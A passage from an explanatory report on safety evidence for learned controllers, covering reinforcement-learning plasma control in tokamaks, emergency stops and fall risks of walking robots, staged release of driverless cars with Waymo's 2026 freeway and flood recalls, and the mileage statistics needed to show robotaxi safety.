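The policy also held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds. The team thought conventional methods could probably do this too, but only after a lot of design work.

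These results show that the simulator was accurate enough to train a policy for real discharges, but they don't provide a failure rate. The errors for the basic test cover 0.9 seconds of control, or 9,000 rounds of commands, in a single plasma. The team ran one controller twice under the same conditions and got similar results, which is encouraging, but two runs are a very small sample.

### When control of the plasma is lost

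If a controller loses control of the plasma, the plasma can hit the wall or collapse suddenly, which physicists call a disruption. The plasma's heat then reaches the wall within milliseconds, and its collapsing current puts large forces on the vessel. The fusion reaction stops by itself, so the damage is mostly to the machine.

Degrave and colleagues state that their controllers "are not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions", although training penalised conditions associated with them. For a tokamak that can't tolerate certain disruptions, they recommend a separate layer of protection, such as an interlock or a simpler fallback controller. They don't describe TCV's interlocks or any automatic return to the ordinary controller, so outsiders can't judge how quickly the machine would have ended a bad discharge.

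| What goes wrong | Likely cost | Barrier outside the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Loon balloon drifts away from its target | Lost phone service for days or weeks | Fleet software or an engineer gives it a new task |
| Loon balloon uses too much power | Loss of contact and control | Minimum battery charge |
| Loon balloon's pressure rises too far | Loss of the balloon and danger below | Onboard pressure control, then parachutes |
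| TCV plasma has the wrong shape | A spoiled experiment | None needed for safety |
| TCV plasma disrupts | A lost discharge and possible damage | A vessel that can withstand it, plus any interlocks |

The safety argument at TCV therefore depends heavily on the vessel's ability to survive a failure. This wouldn't carry over to a large reactor. The magnetic energy of a plasma current I is

E = ½LI²

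where L is its inductance. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, is designed for a current of 15 million amperes, 100 times the 150 kA in TCV's basic test. Even with the same inductance, its plasma current would store 10,000 times as much magnetic energy. A disruption that costs TCV one experiment could cause expensive damage at ITER, so the protection there would have to be much stronger even if the policy were equally good.

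### Later work on tokamaks

Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, improved the TCV method. They reduced shape errors by up to 65 per cent in simulation and trained policies for new tasks at least three times as fast. They also tested the new controllers on TCV. These improvements make learned control more useful to physicists, but a more accurate controller still needs an interlock.

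At DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, Seo, Kim and colleagues used a learned controller to prevent tearing instabilities, a common cause of disruptions (*Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, 2024). In a tearing instability, the magnetic field lines inside the plasma break and reconnect, which lets heat escape. The researchers first trained a network on past experiments to predict the likelihood of tearing. They then trained a policy by RL to keep the plasma's pressure high while the predicted likelihood stayed below a threshold. In real discharges, the policy adjusted the heating power and the plasma's shape, and kept the predicted likelihood below the threshold under conditions that usually make tearing more likely.

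The policy at DIII-D had less direct control than the one at TCV. It set the total heating power and the desired shape, and ordinary controllers worked out the commands for the heating beams and coils. Those controllers could still enforce their own constraints if the policy output poor targets. The threshold is a weaker safeguard, because the policy learned from the same predictor that estimates the risk. If the predictor misses a type of instability, the policy won't have been trained to avoid it.

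Google DeepMind released the plasma simulator TORAX in May 2024. In October 2025, it announced a partnership with Commonwealth Fusion Systems to use TORAX and RL for SPARC, a tokamak that the company is building in Massachusetts. SPARC is meant to produce more fusion power than it takes to heat its plasma. Its plasma current will be far larger than TCV's, so a learned controller on SPARC will need the separate machine protection that the TCV team recommended.

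## Walking robots sold with learned controllers

Makers of walking robots sell or lease their machines, whereas Loon and the TCV team operated their own, so the controller may run in a factory where nobody from the maker is present. Four-legged robots such as Boston Dynamics' Spot and ANYbotics' ANYmal inspect industrial sites. Unitree sells robot dogs, and Agility Robotics' two-legged Digit carries bins in factories and warehouses.

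A walking robot needs power to stay upright, so cutting the power, the usual way to make an industrial machine safe, can make it fall on somebody.

### From body measurements to motor torque

A typical locomotion policy reads the tilt and rotation of the body, the angle and speed of each joint, and the requested walking direction. It then outputs a target angle for each joint. A fast conventional controller turns each target into a torque:

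torque = k₁ × (target angle − measured angle) − k₂ × joint speed

The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring, and the second slows it like a damper. Suppose k₁ is 100, k₂ is 2, and a knee is 0.3 radians short of its target while turning towards it at 2 radians per second. The motor then applies 30 − 4 = 26 newton-metres (Nm).

China's first national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect in April 2027, include minimum speeds for sensing and control. According to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), the robot must update its body measurements at least 200 times a second and recompute its whole-body motion at least every 20 milliseconds. The joint controllers should run at least once a millisecond, so they may run 20 times before their targets change.

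Limits on torque, speed and motor temperature act at the joint, so they work whatever the network outputs. They protect the motors and restrict how hard a limb can push, but they can't keep the robot on its feet. If the network sets a target 3 radians away, the formula gives about 300 Nm, and a 90 Nm limit reduces this to 90 Nm. Reducing an extreme command usually makes the plant in a data centre safer, but it may leave a walking robot with too little torque to hold its body up. The same may happen when a hot motor cuts its own output.

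In Spot, by contrast, a learned policy now handles the part of the strategy that is hard to program, while a model-based controller still does the rest, according to Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*. Spot's older system ran dozens of model-based controllers in parallel, each with a different plan for the next steps, and used the one with the best score.

### Training for slippery floors

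Engineers train these policies in simulation with domain randomisation, as at TCV. They vary the floor's friction and the robot's mass, and push the robot at random moments. Boston Dynamics ran more than a million simulations with different stairs, terrain and friction, and rewarded the policy for following directions without falling or bumping into things.

Agility Robotics trained a network with fewer than a million parameters to control the whole body of its Digit robot. According to the company's post *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*, training took three or four days and covered decades of simulated time. The team picked random hand positions from everywhere the robot can reach, because recordings of human movement contain few examples at the edges of that range. The post doesn't specify which customers' robots use this network.

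*High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) describes a way to make the simulator more accurate. The researchers compared data from the real and simulated robots, then adjusted the simulator's unknown parameters to reduce the difference. With their policy, Spot handled slippery surfaces and ran at more than 5.2 m/s, over three times the top speed of its default controller.

A robot that walks faster without falling can still be more dangerous to the people around it. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Spec Sheet* (2020) lists a weight of 32.5 kg and a top speed of 1.6 m/s, which gives about 42 joules of kinetic energy. At 5.2 m/s, the same robot would have about 440 joules and could injure someone much more badly by running into them.

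### Test hours and fall rates

Boston Dynamics tests new policies on its own fleet of Spot robots, which runs for more than 2,000 hours a week on stairs, on various floors and in simulated weather. Engineers add a fall to the training or evaluation set only if they can reproduce it in simulation, so the method is weakest where the simulator is inaccurate.

A fleet of this size provides enough data to measure walking reliability quickly. If the robots fall once every 300 hours on average, they would fall about 27 times in four weeks. A policy that halved the rate would reduce that to about 13 falls, a difference that is probably not due to luck. Four weeks of data would provide almost no information about how often a robot injures a passer-by.

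Boston Dynamics reports "hundreds of hours" between falls for Spot's older controller, which lacked the learned part. It says that Spot now falls less often but gives no new figure. It should have the data, because its *Spot Privacy Notice* lists falls and collisions among the events that a connected robot reports.

Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours and operate at nine customer sites, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). The article gives no fall rate. All models before Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, had to work behind physical barriers.

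### Three ways to stop a robot on legs

| Stop | What the joints do | What must still work | Where the robot ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled sit-down | Keep the balance, slow down, then fold | Sensors, computer, balance controller and motors | Close to where it stopped |
| Damped collapse | Resist movement without following a target | Motor electronics | In a heap near its feet, if the floor is level |
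| Power cut | Go limp, unless they have brakes | Only the switch | Possibly anywhere within its own length |

If a humanoid 1.75 m tall topples stiffly while standing still, it can hit anything within 1.75 m of its feet, an area of π × 1.75², or 9.6 m². If its arms are stretched half a metre beyond its head, the area grows to 15.9 m². A damped collapse that stays within 1 m covers 3.1 m², and a seated robot with a radius of 0.5 m covers 0.8 m². A limp robot will often crumple instead of toppling, but engineers can't count on that.

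The fall is also fast. A stiff, uniform body of this height starting from a five-degree lean hits the floor in about 1.25 seconds, with its head moving at about 7 m/s.

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, an earlier version of Digit had a safety controller outside the robot, and Digit could fall if communication with that controller failed. The company had to redesign how the robot stops, so it put a safety computer on board and added a "category 1" stop. This stop keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

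Digit's safety computer meets performance level d, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. In the usual standard for machine safety, this means the safety function fails dangerously less than once per million hours. This limit doesn't apply to how often Digit falls.

A controlled sit-down also needs a controller that can balance the robot. Agility calls its learned whole-body controller an "always on" safety layer, but doesn't say whether this network carries out the emergency stop. If the network does, the stop depends on the component that may have caused the emergency. The safety computer could still cut the power, but then the robot would fall.

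Spot has the same problem on stairs. Boston Dynamics' *SPOT User manual*, in an early edition that predates the learned controller, says that the robot sits three seconds after losing its wireless connection and switches off its motors after eight. On stairs or a slope, it may slide or fall as it tries to sit. The company tells users to stay at least 2 m away and never to stand below the robot, because it could kill someone if it fell from a height.

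Other makers and users choose different stops. The University of Melbourne's *Operational Health & Safety* guidance for a robot dog uses a damping command as the emergency stop. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* tells users of its four-legged robot to allow up to 1 m for a safety stop on flat ground, and more on slopes. That robot may also cut motor power when it detects a fall, which makes more sense than cutting power while it is still upright.

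### What makers ask of their customers

Much of the safety argument for Spot depends on the customer following limits on its use. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023) says that the robot is not intended for use in homes or near children, except where its documentation allows it. The specification sheet limits Spot to slopes of up to 30 degrees, steps of up to 30 cm and temperatures from −20 to 45°C. Emesent's *Limitations & Safety* is stricter for Spots that carry the company's mapping equipment, and advises against temperatures above 35°C, grass, water, glass and lifts.

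The specification sheet also says that Spot keeps a set distance from people and obstacles. But *Operational Safety*, a guide for users, warns that the robot may collide with people despite its obstacle detection. For a Spot with an arm, Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025) requires a separate risk assessment of each finished application. The manual defines an operator as someone trained and authorised.

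Unitree's robots come with similar advice. InDro Robotics' *Safety Instructions*, a reseller's guide to the Unitree Go2, tells users to keep the robot in view and at least 2 m from crowds, obstacles and water. The UAL Creative Computing Institute's *Using Go1 Edu robot dog by Unitree* requires only 1 m but restricts the older Go1 to trained adults and bans it from stairs. These rules would protect people just as well if an engineer had written the walking controller by hand.

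### Does distance carry the argument?

The number of people hit by falling robots depends on two things:

hits per year = falls per year × share of falls with somebody in reach

Suppose a warehouse has 150 humanoids that each work 2,000 hours a year and fall once every 300 hours. Together they fall 1,000 times a year. If somebody is within reach for 1 per cent of those falls, ten people are hit each year. If the robots had a controller that fell a tenth as often, one person would still be hit. A barrier that keeps everybody out of reach would prevent all ten collisions, even with the original controller.

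The claim that bystanders are safe around Digit therefore depends on the barriers, not on the walking tests. Agility says that the onboard safety computer, the controlled stop and a hand-held control pendant were not enough to guarantee people's safety.

The barrier has to suit the robot, though. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interview about Agility's robots, the barriers are about waist high. If a stiff robot 1.75 m tall stands 1.2 m from a barrier 1 m high and falls towards it, the robot's head ends up about 15 cm past the barrier. People would have to stay back from the barrier, or the robot would have to work farther from it.

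Reliable walking still matters for safety, because somebody has to go in and deal with a fallen robot. In the warehouse above, this could happen 1,000 times a year. Boston Dynamics says that fewer falls mean fewer interventions by operators.

Spot is a partial exception because it can work without a cage. Its 2 m rule works only if people know about it and follow it, so it is much weaker than a wall. But Spot stands only 84 cm tall, and on a level floor it can't fall far. The argument that Spot is safe therefore relies partly on its size and weight instead of the barriers used for Digit.

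There is little public evidence about accidents. Agility mentions demonstrations in which robots bumped into or even struck people, and blames the robots' makers for neglecting safety, but it doesn't identify any cases. Outsiders can't calculate an injury rate without incident reports and operating hours from the makers.

### What the standards cover

ISO published a thorough revision of its industrial robot standard in February 2025, according to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots*. ISO 10218-1 covers the robots, and ISO 10218-2 covers complete applications and robot cells. ISO 10218-1 excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public (ISO, 2025).

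ISO 10218 also leaves out the risks of a robot that moves around. The proposal to ISO for a new standard points out that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots and that the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. As a result, none of the three standards fully covers a humanoid in a factory.

ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. ISO listed it as a working draft in June 2025. By mid-2026, ISO had begun consultation on a committee draft, which is well short of a published standard. The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced, in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. A planned second part will cover integrating these robots into complete applications.

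The draft standard doesn't cover homes, robots that a person steers the whole time, or hazards specific to nuclear sites and extreme climates. Boston Dynamics' customers already use Spot in nuclear decommissioning and in frozen Arctic mines, so the finished standard may not cover every hazard these robots face.

Other new standards mostly measure how well a robot works. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026) reports on an international standard for testing legged robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles. China's standards require a humanoid to walk stably at 1 m/s or more on a flat floor and to pick up rigid objects with at least 90 per cent success. A robot could meet all of these requirements and still fall on someone, though the Chinese standards also recommend a maximum speed of 0.5 m/s near people.

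### Sharing a workplace

Agility wants Digit 5, which ships in 2027, to work near people without barriers. The robot uses cameras and other sensors to detect people, then moves away, stops or sits down, as Tangermann (2026) describes in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. The person detector therefore replaces the barrier, and the safety argument has to account for people it misses.

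The detector also has to work from far enough away. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s without noticing it, and the robot approaches at 1 m/s. It takes 0.3 seconds to detect the person and two seconds to brake and sit, during which it moves another 0.5 m. Once seated, it takes up 0.5 m in front of its centre. The detection distance must be at least

(1.6 + 1.0) × 0.3 + 1.6 × 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 ≈ 5.0 m

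If the person comes around a corner 3 m away, the robot can't finish sitting down before they meet. Walking at 0.5 m/s would reduce the distance needed only to about 4.5 m, because the person covers most of it. But it would cut the robot's kinetic energy by three quarters.

Sensors mounted around the building could detect the person before the robot can. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on systems that extend sensing beyond the robot's own sensors, and on a pendant that lets a supervisor stop the robot. The pendant would be little help at the corner because the encounter lasts less than two seconds.

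Agility's 65,000 hours are good evidence that its robots can do useful work, but they come from robots behind barriers, so they don't show how often Digit 5 will fail to detect a person or fail to sit down in time. Agility says that developers should measure how well AI performs in safety functions, including how it fails, and keep checking it after release. In its account of Digit 5's design, it hasn't given a miss rate.

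### Entering homes

A factory employer can train everyone, keep the floor clear and carry out a risk assessment, but households do none of this. In Koetsier (2026), *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit lists children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects among the difficulties of working in homes. Cass thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless-car companies in collecting and learning from failures. iMerit has a commercial interest in that view, but the makers have published little fall or injury data that contradicts it.

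People at home may also be unable to get out of the way. A toddler on the floor can be too close for the robot to sit down safely, and a robot carrying hot soup can't safely let go. On a staircase, the robot can fall on someone below whether it sits down or its power is cut. Agility accepts that homes will need far more advanced safety technology and stronger evidence, and plans to work in industry, shops and healthcare first.

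## Staged release and limits on where a system may operate

Agility's plan to put its robots in factories before homes is a form of staged release. The developer starts by deploying the system where mistakes do little harm and widens the conditions as evidence comes in. A driverless car's operational design domain (ODD) specifies the roads, speeds, times and weather in which it may drive itself. A company can narrow the ODD to reduce risk without changing the network, for example by keeping its cars off the road in heavy rain.

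### From recordings to a public service

New driving software usually goes through five stages:

| Stage | What it can reveal | What would justify moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Offline replay of recorded trips | Objects the software misses, and commands very unlike the recorded driver's | Results at least as good as the old version's, including in closed-loop simulation |
| Shadow mode | Wrong predictions in current traffic, and software too slow for the car's computer | Engineers have explained the disagreements with the driver and fixed the dangerous ones |
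| Supervised operation | What happens when the software's own commands take effect | Takeovers are rare, and simulations suggest that few would have ended in a crash |
| Small unsupervised area | Whether the car, its fallbacks and the remote staff cope without a safety driver | Enough miles for a useful statistical limit, and an explanation for every serious event |
| Expansion | Problems specific to new places or to a large fleet | Evidence about whatever is new in each place |

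Companies don't always follow this order. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *In the Driver's Seat*, interviewed one expert at each of nine companies and found that teams return to earlier kinds of test as the software changes. They choose each test for what it can reveal; software simulation, for instance, can't expose a hardware failure or a communication delay. The interviewees had no settled way to decide when the evidence was comprehensive and convincing enough. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited seven of the nine through existing contacts.

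Similar stages appear outside driving, as in the replay, live-data and supervised tests at the Yokkaichi chemical plant.

A small release also limits how much harm a hidden fault can do. Suppose a software update causes a dangerous event once every 100,000 miles, and the company needs three days after the first event to investigate and stop the cars. If 50 cars each drive 100 miles a day, they cover 15,000 miles in those three days, so the expected number of further events is 0.15. With 4,000 cars, it is 12. But the small fleet takes 20 days on average to have a first event and reveal the fault, compared with six hours for the large one.

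### Why shadow mode can't test a command

In shadow mode, new software runs on live data but its commands have no effect. At its Autonomy Day in April 2019, Tesla described a network that predicts when a car in the next lane is about to cut in. Tesla ran the network in shadow mode on customers' cars, collected the cases it got wrong and used them to improve it before letting it influence the driving.

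This works well for predictions because the other car soon either cuts in or stays in its lane, so the recording contains the right answer. A large fleet also encounters rare situations quickly. If 100,000 cars drive 30 miles a day, something that happens once in a million miles turns up about three times a day.

Commands are harder to judge. If the new software would have braked and the driver kept going, the recording contains only what happened when the driver kept going. Nobody learns whether the car behind would have stopped in time. In the notation used for the hot-water tank, the recorded states follow

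xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π_driver(xₜ), wₜ)

and shadow mode adds only the commands π_new(xₜ) that the new software would have given in those states. It never produces the states that those commands would have led to, and other drivers' reactions, which are part of wₜ, would have changed too.

Small errors can therefore look harmless in shadow mode. Suppose the new software steers slightly too far left, enough to make the car drift by 2 cm a second. The human driver keeps the car centred, so the two steering commands differ only slightly at every moment. If the software were in control and didn't correct the drift, a car 1.9 m wide would cross the line of a 3.7 m lane after 45 seconds. Shadow mode can't show whether the software would correct it, because the driver never lets the car get that far from the centre.

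Another weakness of comparing the software with the driver is that the driver may be wrong. If both make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to investigate.

Supervised operation closes much of this gap because the software's commands take effect. But when a safety driver takes over, engineers can't observe what would have happened otherwise and have to estimate it by simulation.

### Waymo's readiness criteria

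Before Waymo removes the safety driver, it has to consider risks that the driver used to cover, such as a system failure that the car must handle by itself. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* describes how the company sets performance criteria before it launches a new software version or widens the operational design domain (ODD). If the analysis reveals critical problems, Waymo delays the launch or expansion.

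Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, turned this into twelve acceptance criteria. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies them before safety-relevant software updates, new service areas and new vehicle platforms. Together, the criteria are meant to establish four things:

- The software meets its stated requirements.
- It performs well for the particular service and location.
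- The company has reduced the known risks.
- Monitoring is in place to catch new ones.

Waymo relies on both numerical evidence and judgement because it thinks no single measure is enough. A steering committee and a Safety Board oversee the decision to launch. After the launch, the company compares its predictions with what happens on the road.

A release that isn't acceptable at full scale might be acceptable in a smaller area or with fewer cars. Kusano and colleagues describe how Waymo compares the results of its simulated collision tests with those of its other methods, and can change the scope or scale of its driverless service based on the comparison.

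Waymo's post doesn't include pass marks or results for any release, so readers can't tell how close a version came to failing. The company acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to judge readiness. In the journal version of the paper, Favaro (2026) cautions that the criteria depend on good safety management and on a company's culture and procedures.

### Freeways and construction zones

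Waymo's cars drove on California freeways for years before the company offered public freeway rides in November 2025 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). By November 2026, the service covered freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

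Problems with construction zones led to two recalls. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and the cars may stay in service while the company fixes it. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the account of the spring events that Waymo gave to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The dates from October to 9 November come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), and the date of California's ban comes from Paoletto.

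| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | One car passes a ramp closure sign and enters a construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | The same thing happens five more times |
| From 20 April | A safety committee meets and restricts freeway driving until the cars get better information about closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
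| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo starts to update the software |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more events in closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |

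These 24 events were far from independent. Fifteen of them happened on three days, probably because many cars with the same software came to the same closure. Unlike a single human driver who misreads a row of cones, a fleet can repeat the mistake until somebody changes the software or closes the road to the fleet.

The years of earlier freeway driving apparently didn't prevent this. One possible reason is that a safety driver who sees cones ahead takes over, so the test record contains a takeover instead of a car driving among construction workers. A smaller test fleet also passes fewer closures, and the software may have changed since those drives.

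### A car can recognise a closed lane and still enter it

In the June filing to NHTSA, Waymo attributes the events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, didn't recognise the construction zone, or both. The wording doesn't show how often each happened. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars who said the trouble began near a merge, where a car has to respond to several hazards at once.

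A hypothetical planner shows why both causes matter. Let p be the software's estimate of the probability that a lane is closed, and c the penalty it assigns to driving in a closed lane. Entering the lane has an expected penalty of p × c. Suppose staying in a crowded merge has a penalty of 8 and the car picks the option with the lower expected penalty.

| Situation | p | c | Cost of entering | Choice |
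|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear recognition, low priority | 0.9 | 5 | 4.5 | Enter |
| Poor recognition, high priority | 0.3 | 20 | 6 | Enter |
| Clear recognition, high priority | 0.9 | 20 | 18 | Stay |

Neither a better cone detector nor a higher penalty for entering a closed lane would be enough alone to keep this car out. With an extremely high penalty, the car might stay out of a closed lane even when entering it would avoid a crash. An onboard validation layer would stop the car only if that layer also treated the lane as closed.

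Waymo's June update addressed both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones, gave them priority over other hazards and made the car slow down when it might be in one. The company also improved its information about planned closures and let remote staff give more help to a car that had entered one.

### Withdrawing permission

The seven Bay Area events took place on 18 May, and Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. The software update began 28 days after the restriction, and freeway service started to return after 37 days. If Waymo had been unable to restrict where its cars drove, they would have stayed on freeways for four weeks with a known fault, and neither the network nor any test result could have protected construction workers during that time.

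Waymo could act this quickly because it owns all the affected cars. A company that has sold its robots may have to persuade each customer to stop using them.

In November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit, as Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. According to Paoletto, the DMV cited three cars that had entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. It also cited a car on Interstate 280 that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic. Rivers reports that this car drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it. The order applied only in California, but Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets.

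Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. The one for closed freeway lanes covers 4,488 vehicles, compared with 3,871 in June, and includes the company's newer sixth-generation system. Waymo reported no related collisions or injuries. The other recall concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had already finished the software update for this recall on 6 November.

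On 30 November, Waymo still had no final remedy for the closed-lane fault, and its driverless cars were still off the freeways. Before they can return to freeways in California, the company has to prove that the cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. It plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, so freeway driving has gone back from the unsupervised stage to the supervised one.

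### Flooded roads

A flood in April 2026 led to a similar response. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. As on the freeways, better detection alone would not have been enough, because the car had detected the hazard but reacted to it wrongly.

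Waymo narrowed its approved scope of operation the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads with a raised risk of flooding. Four days later, its Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), and the tighter limits served as the interim remedy.

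### Do the quick fixes work?

In June, the safety researcher Philip Koopman argued in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo had repeatedly kept its cars running after a hasty fix, only for the problem to return. His examples were floods, school buses and construction zones. He criticised the company for apparently taking no action after the first Phoenix event until five more had happened eight days later. He also asked whether Waymo's move towards end-to-end machine learning had made faults harder to fix, but gave no evidence that it had.

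Waymo presents the same history as evidence that its safety process works. According to Wilkins, a spokesperson called the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" and said the company's data confirm that its cars make roads safer. Waymo responded quickly in May, and the filing describes several rounds of internal review.

These accounts can both be true, because a fleet can have a low overall crash rate and still have a particular fault that its owner can't fix. The evidence since June favours Koopman on whether the fixes worked. Every driverless car had received the June update by 29 June, but eight events in closed lanes followed in October and early November, and three more came within days of the next update. Waymo's own readiness criteria apply to safety-relevant software updates, so the June version should have passed them.

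Waymo's school-bus record also supports him. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus and then set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo updated the software on every affected car, but Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the update had failed.

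Koopman's suggestion that recalls tend to follow news coverage is weaker, and he accepts that the timing doesn't prove a cause. The flood filing also describes only one event, but it calls the new restrictions "additional", which implies that Waymo already had some.

His most useful point is that temporary operating restrictions are hard to get right because the world keeps changing. The freeway case supports this. The restrictions after the April events lasted only until Waymo had better information about closures, and seven cars entered closed lanes in May. But taking driverless cars off freeways altogether is much simpler, since it keeps them out of all freeway construction zones.

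### How a car can tell that it has left its ODD

A car can check some limits from its map and clock. If the ODD excludes freeways, the route planner removes them before the trip starts, without relying on the cameras. Other limits depend on temporary conditions, such as road closures. A list of planned closures won't include one that a road crew sets up after a crash, and it may be wrong if work starts early. The car then has to recognise the closure itself, using the same kind of perception that might be failing.

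The car also has to recognise the closure in time. At 65 mph (29 m/s), a car that brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 140 m to stop, plus the distance it travels before braking begins. If it recognises the closure only when it reaches the first cones, it will stop well inside, where it may be among workers. Stopping just outside may leave it in fast traffic. To leave its ODD safely, the car therefore needs both a detector and a plan, such as slowing down early and asking remote staff for help.

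False alarms make onboard detection harder still. Suppose a detector recognises 95 per cent of flooded road sections and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of dry ones.

| Share of sections with flooding | Correct alarms per million sections | False alarms per million sections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000, ordinary weather | 9.5 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100, severe storm | 9,500 | 990 |

In ordinary weather, fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct, so a car that stopped for every alarm would block many dry roads. In the storm, about nine alarms in ten are correct, but the detector still misses 500 flooded sections in every million. The company can therefore use weather information to decide when to trust the detector's alarms and when to keep the cars away so that a missed flood does no harm.

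Conditions that nobody thought to include are the hardest to handle. Excluding smoke from the ODD of the Zoox vehicle that drove into it in Las Vegas would have made no difference unless something detected the smoke. Engineers can train a network to flag scenes unlike its training data, as in the controller that ENEOS and Preferred Networks planned for a chemical plant. But the network may flag harmless scenes and miss dangerous ones that look familiar. For example, a flooded lane can look much like a wet one, and the danger depends on the water's depth, which a camera may not be able to measure.

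## Crash statistics as evidence for learned driving

Once driverless cars are in service, researchers can compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. The comparison covers the learned driver together with its checks, the remote staff and the limits on where the cars may go. It requires many miles driven by the same system whose safety is in question.

### How many miles without a death?

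Suppose every mile carries the same small probability p of a death. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that a death-free record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For a very small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the same 3/n rule used for simulated runs and balloon flights. If p were higher than 3/n, a clean record this long would occur less than one time in 20.

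About 1.1 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.000000011, or about 273 million, miles without a death. The argument comes from Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, *Driving to Safety*, which used a rate of 1.09 to calculate 275 million miles. *Driving to Safety* estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

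A real fleet will have some deaths, and showing that it is better than human drivers can take much longer. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ the fleet's true rate, the miles needed for an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the difference are

n = λ × (2.49 / (λ₀ − λ))²

It would take more than 11 billion miles of driving to show from death rates that a fleet is 20 per cent safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove safety before release by test driving alone. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so comparing injury rates takes fewer miles. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher than theirs.

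These totals depend on the benchmark. The figure of 1.1 covers deaths on all roads, but a city robotaxi mostly uses ordinary streets. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in Waymo's operating areas, excluding freeways. That is 2.2 vehicles per 100 million miles, which halves the required distance to about 136 million miles.

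Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over that distance. Even if Waymo had only two, the difference could be luck, because a fleet no better than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes as a separate outcome and says it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

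### Comparing crash counts

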